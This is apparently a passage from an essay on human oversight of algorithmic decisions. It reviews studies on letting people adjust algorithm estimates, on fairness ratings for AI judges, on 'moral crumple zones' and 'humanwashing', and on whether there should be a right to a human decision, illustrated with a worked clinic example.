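Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested both parts of this trade-off. In 2021 they asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict American high-school students' percentile ranks in a maths test from short profiles that listed facts such as favourite subject and family background. Before each of four blocks of five profiles, participants chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected the estimates so that the two never differed by more than two percentiles. Participants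 earned more money for more accurate predictions.

For 108 participants, the chosen estimate became their final answer. The other 184 could change the estimate as much as they liked, but 40% of the time it came from the source they had not chosen. The researchers did this to separate the effect of the source from the effect of choosing it.

| | Estimate was final | Estimate was adjustable |
|---|---|---|
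| Chose the algorithm | 66% | about 73% |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| Confidence in own predictions, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |

Being able to adjust the estimates made people more willing to use the algorithm and more confident, but less accurate. They changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not simply approving them. But they adjusted estimates that were off by at least 26 percentiles slightly less often than those with smaller errors (60% compared with 64%), and by smaller amounts. Participants had only the profile that the model had used, so they had little chance of recognising a student who had done much better or worse than the profile suggested. A teacher who knew the student might have done better.

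The loss of accuracy was small, and in some settings the extra uptake could make up for it. Suppose that everyone who turned the algorithm down had to rely on a worse estimate. On these figures, allowing adjustments would lower the average error overall if that alternative were off by more than about 24 percentiles:

0.66 × 17.4 + 0.34 × 24 ≈ 0.73 × 18.0 + 0.27 × 24 ≈ 19.6.

In the experiment, the alternative was as accurate as the algorithm, so greater uptake could not improve the predictions. Participants also chose between two sources of advice, so the experiment does not show how many clinicians would abandon a model if they lost the right to overrule it.

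Sele and Chugunova asked participants how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The average answer was 75, and half of the participants chose more than 85, although they generally liked algorithms. They might have been willing to give up some accuracy for human oversight, or they might not have realised that they were giving any up, since the researchers never told them how well their predictions had turned out.

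These participants were making decisions about strangers, and people may feel differently when a decision is about them. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked members of the public to rate the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. Respondents rated the proceedings before the human judge as fairer. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions that people could interpret, and it seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that a machine could not understand the parties. If so, the preference for humans may weaken as people come to see AI as more accurate. The cases were also hypothetical, so the study provides little evidence of how people react after a real judge or machine has ruled against them.

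### Blame without control

Even if the public wants a human in the system, that person may be blamed for a failure they had little influence over. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and its makers.

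One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing information, and they stalled the aircraft. Elish does not deny their mistakes, but points out that years of automation had left them with little practice for when it failed. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a driver who has to take over from an autonomous car moments before a crash, and is therefore set up to fail and be blamed.

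Something similar could happen in a clinic, even without a dramatic handover. The clinician in the earlier calculation corrects 40% of the errors of a 95% accurate model and spoils 3% of its right answers. Out of 1,000 patients, 30 of the model's errors get through and the clinician adds about 28 new ones. If the clinician signs every file, they take the blame for all 58 mistakes, although the model made more than half of them. The model alone would have made 50 mistakes.

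Ben Green makes a broader case against relying on oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that they depend on abilities people mostly lack, such as telling when an algorithm is wrong. In a passage that *Humanwashing* quotes, Green warns that these policies let agencies "adopt flawed algorithms" and "shirk accountability" for the harm. He would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before it starts using the algorithm.

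*Humanwashing* takes its title from greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how green their products are. It argues that the phrase "human in the loop" makes a system sound safe without any account of what the human does. Organisations can have a legal motive for this as well as a commercial one. The rights in Article 22 apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company may add a person to avoid them. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, would have created a similar incentive by excluding systems in which a human played a role. The SCHUFA ruling narrows the Article 22 loophole, but a court still has to work out how much the person really decided.

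Clyde uses social network moderators to illustrate how little control a reviewer can have. An automated system flags posts as suspicious, removes some of them at once and passes others to a moderator. The moderator then ticks boxes that correspond to the company's policies, under pressure to work quickly. The moderator never sees a harmful post that the system fails to flag. Clyde thinks accountability should rest with the executives and engineers who run the system and design the review, since they have the power to change it.

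### What a reviewer needs

None of this proves that human review is always a formality. A clinic can check whether its reviewers meet the conditions in the commentary that Duke Health summarises, including time, knowledge and authority.

Time is the hardest to provide. Clyde argues that an organisation with enough staff to review every decision properly would not need automation, because they could make the decisions themselves. This is persuasive when people have to review every decision, but much less so when they review only appeals or samples. The benefits reviewer with 44 appeals had an hour for each, and the people who appealed had supplied new information.

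Information matters as much as time. A reviewer who sees only the model's score and the data behind it is in the same position as the participants predicting test results, but one who can interview the patient or order another test may learn something the model did not have. The timing of the model's answer may matter too. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found that wrong advice from a supposed AI system affected people's judgements of defendants, especially if people saw the advice before making up their own minds. Answering first did not help the physicians in the heart-sound experiment, though, because they could still change their answers.

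Authority means a reviewer can reverse a decision without having to give more justification than they would for agreeing with it. If overruling the model takes three forms and a call to a manager, while approving its decision takes one click, the reviewer is formally allowed to disagree but discouraged from doing so. The reviewer also needs someone to report recurring mistakes to, because reversing one decision doesn't prevent the same mistake for the next patient.

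*Humanwashing* recommends asking what people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has a meaningful effect. The clinic can measure that effect by planting known errors and by recording how many appeals succeed and how long they take. If reviewers meet all the conditions and still miss most errors, Green's objection holds and the clinic should not present them as a safeguard. It would also be unfair to hold them responsible for the errors they missed.

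### Whether there should be a right to a human decision

The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers whether accuracy, the chance to participate, the need for reasons or wider harms to society could justify one, and finds that none of them justifies it in every case. Human decision-makers can also be inaccurate, biased, hurried and unable to explain themselves. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", a term that covers fair procedure, privacy and discrimination as well as statistical calibration.

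Huq's right would often be worth more to the clinic's patients than a right to have the junior clinician decide. If the junior clinician mislabeled 30% of patients and the model 5%, having the clinician decide would mean wrong labels for 250 more patients in every 1,000. A patient could reasonably prefer a right to a good model, regular audits and a way to challenge the result.

The argument from dignity is that some decisions should not be made about a person unless another person has considered their case, whether or not that makes the decision more accurate. A judge who sends someone to prison is also condemning what they did, and many people think that only someone who can understand blame is in a position to do that. The argument is much weaker for labelling a scan, which condemns nobody. It also applies only if the person actually considers the case. If a clerk approves a refusal in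 three seconds, it is hard to see how that respects the applicant more than honestly telling them that a machine decided.

Dignity matters in the clinic mostly after the label has been chosen. Patients who may have dementia will usually want a person to tell them, answer their questions and notice how they take the news. The junior clinician may do this very well without having chosen the label. But the conversation would go badly if the clinician could do nothing when the patient pointed out an obvious mistake.

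Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision and have it changed, is a better reason for keeping people involved than a general right to a human decision, because it gives them a specific task that someone can check. A second model could review some challenges, perhaps faster and more accurately, but if it shared the first model's mistakes, it would reject the appeals that deserved to succeed. A person with independent information and the authority to reopen the case would be a sensible safeguard. The senior doctor would usually be better suited to this than the junior clinician whose label is in dispute.
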